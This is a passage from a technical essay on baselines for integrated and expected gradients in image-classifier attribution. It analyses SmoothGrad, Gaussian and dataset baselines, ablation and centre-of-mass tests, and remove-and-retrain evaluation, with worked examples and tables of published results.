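For a fixed number of gradient evaluations, drawing a new baseline each time is better than drawing several random points on the same path, because it averages over both the baseline and $\alpha$, while extra points on one path average only over $\alpha$. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that expected gradients performs well with one point per baseline. Its own method, which follows curved paths, needs more points on each path because it has to estimate the path's direction as well as the model's gradient.

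### A linear model sees only the average baseline

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the slope for feature $i$ is always $w_i$. Integrated gradients therefore gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and averaging over baselines gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x; D) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ over the baselines. Averaging over a thousand baselines gives the same scores as using their mean as a single baseline. Uniform noise has a mean of 0.5, so in a linear model it is just an expensive mid-grey image, and mid-grey pixels score zero.

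Averaging over a distribution of baselines can improve on using its mean as the single baseline only if the model is nonlinear. Suppose a pixel adds $(x_i - 0.5)^2$ to the output. A mid-grey pixel contributes 0, and uniform noise contributes $1/12$ on average. The averaged score for a mid-grey pixel is therefore $-0.083$, which correctly shows that it lowers the output compared with a typical random value. A single mid-grey baseline would give a score of 0.

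### A Gaussian centred on the input

The Gaussian baseline in the 2020 article is the input plus random noise, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The baseline's mean is therefore the input itself ($\mu_i = x_i$), so for a linear model the expected attribution is zero for every feature, however large its weight.

To see what happens in a nonlinear model, substitute the baseline into the formula. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ becomes $-\varepsilon_i$, and the blend becomes $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, which gives

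$$\mathrm{EG}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The article's formula has a plus sign before the noise term instead of this minus sign. The error could not show in the article's maps because they plot absolute values.

When $\varepsilon_i$ is positive, the formula counts the slope at a value above the input with a minus sign. When it is negative, the formula counts the slope at a value below the input with a plus sign. If the two slopes are equal, they cancel, and only a change in slope leaves anything behind. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, prove the identity that makes this exact. Let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the smoothed model, meaning the average output over noisy copies of $x$. Then

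$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the curvature of the smoothed model. Applying the identity at each blend, with $s = 1 - \alpha$, gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = -\,\sigma^2\int_0^1 s\,\frac{\partial^2 f_{s\sigma}(x)}{\partial x_i^2}\,ds .$$

So with this baseline, expected gradients measures how sharply the output bends around the input, not how steeply it rises. For the one-feature model $\min(x, 1)$, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and 1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The Gaussian baseline with $\sigma = 0.2$ gives almost 0 at $x = 0.5$, 0.08 at the bend at $x = 1$, and 0 at $x = 2$. These values correctly measure how the output differs from its average over slightly noisy inputs, but few people who want an explanation of a prediction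 are looking for that difference.

Sturmfels and colleagues nevertheless thought the averaged Gaussian maps looked reasonable. Sampling error may explain part of this. In a linear model, the correct score is zero everywhere, but the estimate from $k$ draws is $-w_i$ times the average of $k$ noise values, so its typical size is $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Their maps show absolute values and scale the brightness to the largest scores, so even tiny errors would show up as a speckled picture of the weights, which can look informative.

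The article truncates the baseline to the valid pixel range, which changes the result slightly. For a pixel of brightness 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.2$, clipping negative values to 0 raises the mean baseline to 0.11, so a dark pixel keeps a small part of its linear score.

### Why do SmoothGrad maps look smooth?

SmoothGrad also adds Gaussian noise to the input, but averages the gradients themselves:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon^j)}{\partial x_i}.$$

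Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually gave the clearest maps, and they saw little change after 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye on 200 images.

The 2020 article compares expected gradients with a variant that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, $x_i + \varepsilon_i$. It lists two differences. Expected gradients multiplies by the noise alone, and it samples points along the whole path, while SmoothGrad always uses the noisy end. The first difference matters far more. By the identity above, the SmoothGrad variant averages to

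$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first term is the input times the smoothed slope. Expected gradients with this baseline has no such term, so it measures only curvature, while the variant mostly measures slope, even though the formulas look alike. For a linear model, the variant gives $w_i x_i$, the usual contribution of a feature, and expected gradients gives 0.

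Sturmfels and colleagues use the resemblance to suggest why SmoothGrad maps are smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a network can rely on one and not the next. SmoothGrad adds noise to each pixel independently, which they suggest stops the network from relying on only one pixel in a correlated group.

A small example counts against this. Take two neighbouring pixels that almost always have the same brightness, and a model $f = x_1$ that depends only on the first. SmoothGrad gives 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second at every noise level, because the output does not depend on the second. Independent noise therefore does not spread credit to the neighbour. The noise in a single draw is also independent between pixels, yet the article warns that a map from one random draw can contain artefacts, and it averages over many draws to remove them.

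Smilkov and colleagues offered a different explanation, that the slopes of a network fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. When they changed a photograph by an amount too small to see, the slopes for one pixel changed substantially. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a ripple too small to matter, but its slope, $1 + \cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the ripple in the slope by about 0.000004, which leaves a slope of 1.

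Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations in the model's response to a pixel's value, and averaging over noise reduces them. The result holds even if the pixels are not independent. Torop and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as exactly the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$, and this also holds when the noise is correlated between pixels.

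*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It describes the result as the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. For a smooth model, the smoothed gradient and this series are two ways to write the same average. For a ReLU network, the series is of little use because the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but the smoothing description still holds.

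The smoothing explanation is better supported than the independence one, but it explains only why a pixel's slope becomes steadier, not why neighbouring pixels should end up with similar slopes. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Comparing independent noise with spatially correlated noise of the same strength would test the article's suggestion directly, but the article doesn't report such a comparison.

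A smoother map is also not necessarily more accurate. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable when the network is retrained on different samples, but less faithful to the original gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, in a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, changing the noise level can make the attributions contradict each other. Some of the noise SmoothGrad adds also falls outside the valid pixel range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the resulting share of noise in SmoothGrad maps as high as 12.6%.

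### Training images as baselines

Real photographs have correlations between pixels that random noise lacks. Supervised learning already assumes that the training data and new inputs come from the same distribution, so Erion and colleagues use training images as draws from $D$. For a goldfinch photograph, the scores then add up to the goldfinch logit minus the average goldfinch logit over the training set.

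Averaging over many photographs as baselines largely fixes the problem that black pixels get no attribution when the baseline is black. A black pixel in a killer whale is now compared with the same pixel in many other photographs, only a few of which are black there. With a linear model, however, any pixel that equals the training average still gets zero attribution. The path from baseline to input also still passes through unnatural images, such as a blend of a whale and a kitchen, so using real photographs as baselines does not by itself make the attributions true to the data.

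Someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines, so Erion and colleagues go too far when they say that the method eliminates a choice that integrated gradients requires. Sturmfels, a co-author of that paper, asks in the 2020 article whether using a distribution only postpones the problem. With all of ImageNet as the baseline, the scores explain how a goldfinch photograph differs from an average photograph. Using only photographs of other birds changes the comparison to an average bird, so features that most birds share will probably get less credit.

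Sometimes the purpose determines the baseline. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics that gets more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a baseline of zeros. It also describes a proposal to define "no information" by the model's output, so that a good baseline is one where the classifier is as uncertain as possible between the classes.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) keeps the set of baselines but gives each one a weight that depends on the input, because it argues that a plain average dilutes the useful baselines with unhelpful ones. This might give better maps, but the rule for setting the weights is another choice that affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report their own, which for expected gradients means at least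 the distribution and the number of samples.

### Baselines along a single path

Kamalov and colleagues avoid random sampling by restricting where the baselines can be. They start with an ordinary baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and use every point on the straight line from there to the input as a baseline. If all points are equally likely, the average of integrated gradients reduces to

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

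The only change from integrated gradients is the weight $\alpha$. A point close to the input lies on the path from almost every baseline, so its slope gets nearly full weight, while the slope at a point close to $x'$ gets almost none. A program can compute the scores with evenly spaced steps, using the same amount of compute as integrated gradients. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line.

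Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, if the slopes contain random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third. In a linear model, however, the noise increases by about 15% relative to the scores, because the weight halves every score while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former size. The method also gives more weight to the flat stretch near the input, where Miglani and colleagues had found the noisier maps. It is still blind to black, because it keeps the factor $x_i - x'_i$.

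### Is it the baseline or the path?

Many recent methods change both the baseline and the path. Some use a generative model to turn the photograph into random noise, then follow the model's curved path from the noise back to the photograph. If such a method outperforms integrated gradients with a black-image baseline, the gain could come from either change.

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Emre Kavak and Christian Wachinger (November 2026) separate the two by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

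$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x') + \xi(\alpha), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0.$$

A method is then a rule for choosing $x'$ and a rule for choosing the deviation $\xi$. Only $x'$ affects the total of the scores. If the model is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, $\xi$ has no effect. If the features interact, $\xi$ can change how the credit is divided. For $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a path that raises $x_1$ first gives all the credit to $x_2$ instead of splitting it equally.

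Kavak and Wachinger tested 15 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 photographs of pets and 1,020 of flowers. The classifiers were the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2. Five of the nine metrics measure whether the scores match the effect of changing pixels, three measure whether high scores fall on the object, and one measures whether the map changes when a different class is being explained.

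They had four hypotheses: curved paths are unnecessary; matching each photograph with its own noise image is unnecessary; a single random Gaussian baseline does as well as a generator; and averaging over baselines helps more than averaging over paths. They tested the first three with two generators, PixelDiT and an older diffusion model. The table shows how often each change gave a significantly better or worse result across the metrics, datasets and classifiers.

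| Change | Generator | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path, keep both ends | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Swap noise images between photographs, on straight paths | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Replace the generator with one Gaussian draw and a straight path | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
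| Average 16 Gaussian baselines instead of 16 paths from one | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The evidence against curved paths is strong for the diffusion model but mixed for PixelDiT, where straightening the path made results worse slightly more often than better. The evidence on matched noise images is clearer, because swapping noise images between photographs rarely hurt results and improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator.

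The next table gives average scores over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. The deletion and insertion scores are the areas under the probability curve as the highest-scored pixels are removed or restored, respectively. A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Class similarity measures how similar the maps for two different classes are, and lower is better.

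| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Expected gradients, dataset images | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| Generated path, diffusion | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| Generated path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| 16 random paths from one Gaussian baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.545 |
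| 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

The 16 Gaussian baselines came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. They had a better deletion score than expected gradients in all six combinations. On average, their score was about half as large for the transformer and about a third lower for ResNet-50.

Kavak and Wachinger's Gaussian baseline has much more in common with the uniform noise in the 2020 article than with that article's Gaussian. They draw each value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the photograph, and clip it to their pixel range of −1 to 1. The mean baseline is therefore mid-grey, and about a third of the values end up fully dark or fully bright. In a linear model, the expected score is the weight times the pixel's distance from mid-grey, whereas the 2020 Gaussian gives an expected score of zero.

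The results also don't show that Gaussian noise is a better distribution than real images. Expected gradients used one random point per dataset image, with a nominal budget of 100 steps, while the 16 Gaussian baselines used 1,616 gradient evaluations. A single Gaussian baseline, with about a sixteenth as many evaluations, beat expected gradients on deletion but lost to it on insertion and class similarity. The tests also filled removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which is close to mid-grey and may have favoured Gaussian noise.

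The case for averaging baselines rather than paths also depends on the metric. Averaging 16 random paths from one Gaussian baseline improves deletion about three quarters as much as averaging 16 baselines does, and insertion almost two thirds as much. But it slightly worsens class similarity, which averaging 16 baselines greatly improves.

The most useful missing comparison is with integrated gradients from a single mid-grey image, which Kavak and Wachinger do not include among their 15 methods. For a linear model, averaging over many such Gaussian baselines gives the same attributions as using that one image. In Kim and colleagues' test, replacing black with the mean colour substantially raised the DiffID score of integrated gradients. Some of the advantage of 16 Gaussian baselines over a black one could therefore come from their average colour, which a single grey image would provide with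 a sixteenth of the computation.

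## The top-k ablation test and the centre-of-mass test

The easiest way to choose between baselines is to draw the attribution maps and see which one best picks out the object. Sturmfels and colleagues thought that training images, Gaussian noise and blur all gave reasonable results by that standard. But they did not trust it, and they argued that even a large user study would not solve the problem. Someone who prefers a map because it highlights the bird in an image is assuming that the network recognises birds the way people do.

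Their counterexample is a modified version of MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits in white on black. Each image has a patch in the top-left corner whose brightness encodes the digit. For the digit $y$, the brightness is $255 \times y/9$ on a scale from 0 to 255, so a 3 has a dark grey patch and a 9 has a white one. A network trained on these images classifies over 99% of them correctly. The article then shows two attribution maps, one that highlights the digit and one that highlights the corner.

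The corner map, made using expected gradients with training images as baselines, is correct. Removing the patch from the test images shows that the network relies heavily on the patch. Most people would wrongly pick the map of the digit, which comes from an edge detector followed by smoothing and never uses the network.

The dataset is a variant of decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built to mislead a network in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They put a 4-by-4 grey patch in a randomly chosen corner of each image. The patch's shade was $255 - 25y$ in the training images, where $y$ is the digit's label, and random in the test images. Their network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% of the test images in ordinary MNIST. Plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to altered copies of the input,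 both exposed the problem. In one example, both showed that the network had misclassified a 7 as a 3 because of the patch.

In the 2020 version, the patch for the digit 0 has a brightness of 0, the same as the background. Integrated gradients from a black image therefore assigns this patch no attribution, even if the network uses its blackness to recognise the zero. Training images make better baselines here, since most of them have a brighter patch in that corner.

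### Is this only a problem for doctored data?

Networks rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs too, not only in the example that Sturmfels and colleagues call contrived. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted each object back at a chosen size. When the object was centred and a quarter of the image's width, ResNet-50 classified 39% of images correctly on the original backgrounds and 9% on random ones. For objects half the image's width, the figures were 66% and 47%. So the attribution to the green background in the goldfinch map may be partly correct, even though it looks like a mistake.

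*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had already found that edge detectors produce images strikingly similar to some attribution maps, and concluded that "visual inspection is insufficient" to tell them apart. It proposed an automatic check that compares the map from a trained network with one from a network with random weights. If the two maps look the same, the method may be using only the input image.

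This check can also mislead. Sturmfels and colleagues made another version of MNIST in which the strength of noise scattered over the whole image indicates the digit. They trained one network to over 99% accuracy and left another with random weights. The expected gradients method gave maps that looked the same for both. The trained network's map should look like scattered noise, because the network uses that noise to identify the digit. They accept that the check is useful on unmodified data, but nobody knows what an accurate network's map should look like there.

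### Replacing the top pixels

Ablation tests use the network itself as the judge. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that raised the goldfinch logit, replacing those pixels should lower it. The top-k ablation test works like this:

1. Compute attributions with the baseline under test, and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top fraction $q$ of the pixels and leave the rest alone.
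3. Run the network on the altered image and divide the logit of the true class by its original value.
4. Repeat for larger values of $q$, and average the resulting curves over many images.

In symbols, let $T_q$ be the set of top-ranked pixels and $r_i$ the replacement value for pixel $i$. The test plots

$$R(q) = \frac{f\big(x^{(q)}\big)}{f(x)}, \qquad x^{(q)}_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } i \in T_q,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

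The best baseline under this test is the one whose curve falls fastest. The baseline $x'$ affects only the ranking, and the test then uses the replacement value $r$ to alter the image. Sturmfels and colleagues used two replacement values, the mean and a blurred copy of the photograph.

A model with three pixels shows what the curves look like. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$, with all three pixels equal to 1 and a replacement value of 0. The first two pixels could be neighbours that show the same bit of feather, and the network needs only one of them. The Shapley values are 0.5 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.3 for $x_3$. The table compares the ranking by Shapley value with one that puts $x_3$ first.

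| Pixels replaced | Ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Ranking $x_3, x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley ranking looks worse after one replacement, because $x_2$ can still substitute for $x_1$, but much better after two. The curves cross, so which ranking looks better depends on how many pixels the test replaces, and a reader who looks only at the start of the plot would choose the wrong one.

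The test also depends only on the order of the scores. Attributions of 3, 2 and 1 give the same curve as attributions of 300, 2 and 1, so a low curve is not evidence that the sizes of the scores are right.

### Logits and probabilities

The article's explanation of its plot mixes two quantities. It describes the vertical axis as a fraction of the original logit, which would start at 1. But in its worked example, the model's confidence in "goldfinch" drops from 95% to 60%, and the plotted curve starts at 0.95.

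The logit and the probability can behave differently. Suppose the logit is 10 for "goldfinch" and 7.06 for the only other plausible class, which gives the goldfinch a probability of 95%. If replacing some pixels lowers both logits by 4, the goldfinch logit falls to 60% of its original value, but the probability stays at 95%. The replaced pixels might have shown something all birds share, such as feathers. Only a test on logits would count these pixels as important.

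The fraction of the original logit that remains after ablation changes if a constant is added to every logit, even though the network's probabilities stay the same. Adding 5, for example, turns a fall from 10 to 6 into a fall from 15 to 11, and the fraction rises from 0.60 to 0.73. For a single photograph, this can't change which baseline has the lower curve as long as the original logit stays positive, because every baseline's curve is divided by that same logit. It can change how much each photograph counts in the average, so the height of an averaged curve means less than the order of the curves.

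### What the 2020 test found

Sturmfels and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 correctly classified test images. For each baseline, they computed attributions with 500 samples per image, or half a million gradient evaluations in total. They set the width $\sigma$ to 20 for blur, both as a baseline and as a replacement value, and to 1 for the Gaussian baseline. They used a random ranking of the pixels as the control.

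The training-image and uniform-noise baselines beat most of the others with both replacement values. Blur also did well, and it equalled the leaders when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, though blur has an advantage in that test because the same blurred image is both the baseline and the replacement. The results are plotted in an interactive figure, and the text describes the curves without giving numbers, which is enough to rank the baselines roughly but not to say how large the lead was.

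This ranking differs from the one based on how the maps look, and only training images clearly did well in both. Gaussian noise produced reasonable-looking maps, but the article doesn't single it out for its test results. Uniform noise did very well on the test, but the article doesn't name it among the baselines with the best-looking maps.

Later results only partly support the 2020 ranking. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives these deletion and AIC scores for its variant of integrated gradients.

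| Network | Baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | AIC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Uniform noise | 0.549 | 0.902 |
| | Gaussian noise | 0.558 | 0.904 |
| | Blur | 0.564 | 0.911 |
| ResNet101 | Uniform noise | 0.329 | 0.663 |
| | Gaussian noise | 0.330 | 0.655 |
| | Blur | 0.337 | 0.672 |

Uniform noise does best on the deletion test for both networks, as the 2020 article would lead us to expect, but the gaps are small, at most 0.015. Blur does best on AIC for both networks. Whether someone would recommend uniform noise or blur therefore depends on which of the two tests they ran.

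### Replacing a box instead

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the pixels around a replaced one reveal a lot about what was there. Sturmfels and colleagues say one could therefore argue that replacing pixels one by one is "rather meaningless".

How much of the picture can be recovered after ablation depends on how the replaced pixels are arranged. Inception V4, the network they used, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the top 10% is about 8,940 pixels. If these are scattered at random, each replaced pixel still has about seven of its eight original neighbours, and a person could easily fill in the picture. If they form a solid square, about 95 pixels on a side, 96% of them have no original neighbour left.

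The centre-of-mass test therefore replaces a solid box. It treats the attribution map as if it were a sheet of metal, heavier where the scores are larger, and finds the point where the sheet would balance. If $w_p$ is the weight of the pixel at position $p$, that point is

$$c = \frac{\sum_p w_p\,p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

The test replaces every pixel in a box centred on $c$, again with the mean or a blurred copy, and measures how far the logit falls. Repeating this with larger boxes gives a curve. If the map highlights an important region, the box should cover it and the logit should fall quickly.

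Using the signed attributions as weights can put the centre of mass outside the photograph. The centre-of-mass function in SciPy, a Python library, accepts negative masses, so a score of 3 at column 100 and a score of −2 at column 200 give a centre at column $(300 - 400)/1 = -100$. Completeness also fixes the sum of the signed scores, which is the formula's denominator, at $f(x) - f(x')$. If the network's output is about the same for the baseline as for the photograph, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

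The article does not specify the weights. Its maps show absolute values, and using those as weights would avoid the problem, but evidence against the goldfinch would then shift the box as much as evidence for it.

### Two birds and an empty middle

A single point can't describe a map with more than one important region. For example, a picture 300 pixels wide and high might have a goldfinch in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right. The map correctly shows two equally bright areas, each 60 pixels across, centred on $(50, 50)$ and $(250, 250)$. Their centre of mass is $(150, 150)$, between the birds. A box 100 pixels wide centred there covers positions 100 to 200 in each direction and overlaps neither bird. Ablating it barely changes the logit, so the accurate map fails the test.

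A single important region can cause the same failure if attribution elsewhere in the map is low but not zero. Suppose a decoy image of 28 by 28 pixels has a 4-by-4 patch in the top-left corner, and the patch correctly receives half of the total attribution while the other half is spread evenly over the image. In each direction, the patch is centred at position 1.5 and the even spread at 13.5, so the centre of mass is at 7.5, outside the patch. A box centred there has to be 16 pixels wide, about a third of the image's area, to cover the whole patch. It then also covers much of the digit, so a fall in the logit doesn't show which of the two the network was using.

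### Why a random map did almost as well

In the 2020 results, all the baselines did about equally well on the centre-of-mass test and only slightly better than a map of random Gaussian noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because the object is generally in the middle of the picture, and so is the centre of mass of a random map.

The second half of that explanation is easy to check. Random weights have the same distribution everywhere in the image, and with 89,401 pixels the chance differences average out. If the weights are absolute values of Gaussian noise, their centre of mass is typically about a fifth of a pixel from the middle of the image in each direction. With signed noise, the sum of the weights would often be close to zero, and the centre would fall beyond the left or right edge one time in three. The article's explanation works only for absolute values, so the test almost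 certainly used them.

The control is therefore not really random. It puts a box in the middle of every photograph, where people usually place their subject. Fatima and colleagues found that most objects in ImageNet's validation images are centred near the middle of the picture, and few are in the corners. On average, the rectangle drawn around an object covers about half of the image.

For a typical square object of that size, a box covering the middle 10% of the picture lies entirely within the object's rectangle unless the object is off-centre by more than about a fifth of the image's width. The control therefore removes a large piece of the object in most photographs, and it is hard for any map to do much better. Different maps also tend to produce nearly the same box. Two boxes 95 pixels wide still share about 70% of their area when their centres are 15 pixels apart both horizontally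 and vertically.

The near tie is weak evidence that the baselines are equally good, because it could just as easily occur if the test replaces mostly the same pixels whichever baseline is used.

Switching to a harder set of photographs might not help. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) also found a strong centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections meant to test recognition of objects in unusual forms or poses. It attributes ObjectNet's bias to the tall, narrow shape of smartphone pictures. The usual image preprocessing adds to the bias by shrinking the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeping only the central 224 by 224.

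Pictures with off-centre objects would make a better test. Fatima and colleagues found that "volleyball" was the least centred class in ImageNet. They also made images with objects pasted even further off-centre, in the top-right corner. When the object was 84 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, ResNet-50 still classified 52% of these images correctly on the original backgrounds. A central box covering 10% of the image would overlap less than 1% of such an object, so a map would have to highlight the object to beat the control. It would still be wise to check that the network's predictions relied on the object rather than the background.

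### Unequal convergence and arbitrary settings

Sturmfels and colleagues question whether their own tests can be trusted, and first consider the amount of computation. They gave every method 500 samples, but integrated gradients from one constant image needs fewer samples to converge than an average over random baselines. Using the same number of samples is fair for comparing methods when computing time is fixed, but less fair for testing which baseline would give the best ranking if the calculation were exact.

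The imbalance probably worked against the two leading baselines, training images and uniform noise. Sampling error shuffles the ranking, which moves it towards the random control, and it affects these two more than it affects a constant colour. With more samples, their lead might have grown. The article proposes varying the number of samples as future work.

The widths are a bigger problem. The article calls its choices "somewhat arbitrary" and says that a fuller evaluation would try many values. A blur with $\sigma = 20$ gives 95% of its weight to points within 49 pixels of the centre, a circle about a third as wide as the image. This blur erases a beak but not the general colour of a large bird, so the test gives little evidence about a blur wide enough to erase both.

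The article does not give the brightness scale for the Gaussian baseline's $\sigma$ of 1, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise this strong, kept within the valid range, is close to uniform, since even the farthest possible value is 61% as likely as the pixel's own. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the noise is too faint to see and the baseline is practically the photograph itself, so the attributions measure only the curvature of the model's output near the photograph. A poor curve would count against Gaussian noise in general on the first scale, but only against an unsuitably small $\sigma$ on the second.

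The test could also replace pixels with values other than the mean or a blurred copy. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether uniform noise would do better as a baseline if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, and whether training images would do better if it replaced them with pixels from a different photograph. They ran neither experiment because they considered another problem more pressing. The network was never trained on images full of replaced pixels, so its output may fall for that reason alone.

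## Distribution shift and retraining: what a fall in the output shows

A network can fail on an altered image that still contains much of the information it needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with ResNet-50, which classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels were therefore enough to classify most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

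This result is the basis of the out-of-distribution objection to ablation tests. If replacing the top-ranked pixels lowers the goldfinch logit, the pixels may have been important, or the network may be reacting to the grey specks, and we can't tell which from the fall alone.

The random control in the 2020 test helps a little, because a random ranking puts just as many specks in the picture. But the damage can depend on how the specks are arranged, and a good ranking arranges them differently from a random one.

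*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts the objection but replies that integrated gradients and expected gradients have a similar problem. Both compute gradients at blends of two images, which don't occur in the training data either. Anyone who rejects ablation tests because of distribution shift should therefore also be wary of path methods. But this doesn't make the tests reliable. If the attributions and the test both depend on how the network handles unfamiliar images, a good score may reflect only that shared dependence.

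Some strange images are also worse than others. With a black baseline, the blends are dimmer copies of the photograph, and GoogLeNet's output had usually levelled off by the time they reached about a fifth of full brightness. Dimming is a much milder change than one that cuts accuracy to 0.5%.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
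2. In each image, replace the highest-scored fraction of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" replaced the pixels that an attribution map ranked highest with the mean colour, at settings of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, and trained five new networks for each setting. The new networks can learn that the mean colour carries no information, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held something the rest of the image lacks. A better map should therefore produce a larger fall.

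Hooker and colleagues ran the experiments on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared the attribution methods with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network. The table gives the retrained networks' percentage accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
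| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, from integrated gradients | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| VarGrad, from integrated gradients | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |

Integrated gradients did worse than chance on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

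The poor result for integrated gradients applies to one set-up, a black baseline with 25 steps. The test also ranked pixels by signed score, so those with large negative scores were removed last. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, made integrated gradients slightly better than random.

### Was the worst ranking really wrong?

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, it didn't fall until all twelve had been removed. They concluded that the test without retraining had rewarded a completely incorrect ranking.

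A smaller example suggests another reading. Let the label be the sign of a random number $z$, and let $\eta$ be noise that all three features share:

$$x_1 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta.$$

A model that computes $x_2 - x_3 = 0.2z$ is always right. On its own, $x_3$ contains no information about the label, but subtracting it cancels the noise. If $z$ and $\eta$ are standard normal variables and we replace $x_3$ with its mean of 0, the model is right only 56% of the time. A retrained model can compute $x_2 - x_1 = 0.1z$ instead, which makes it always right again.

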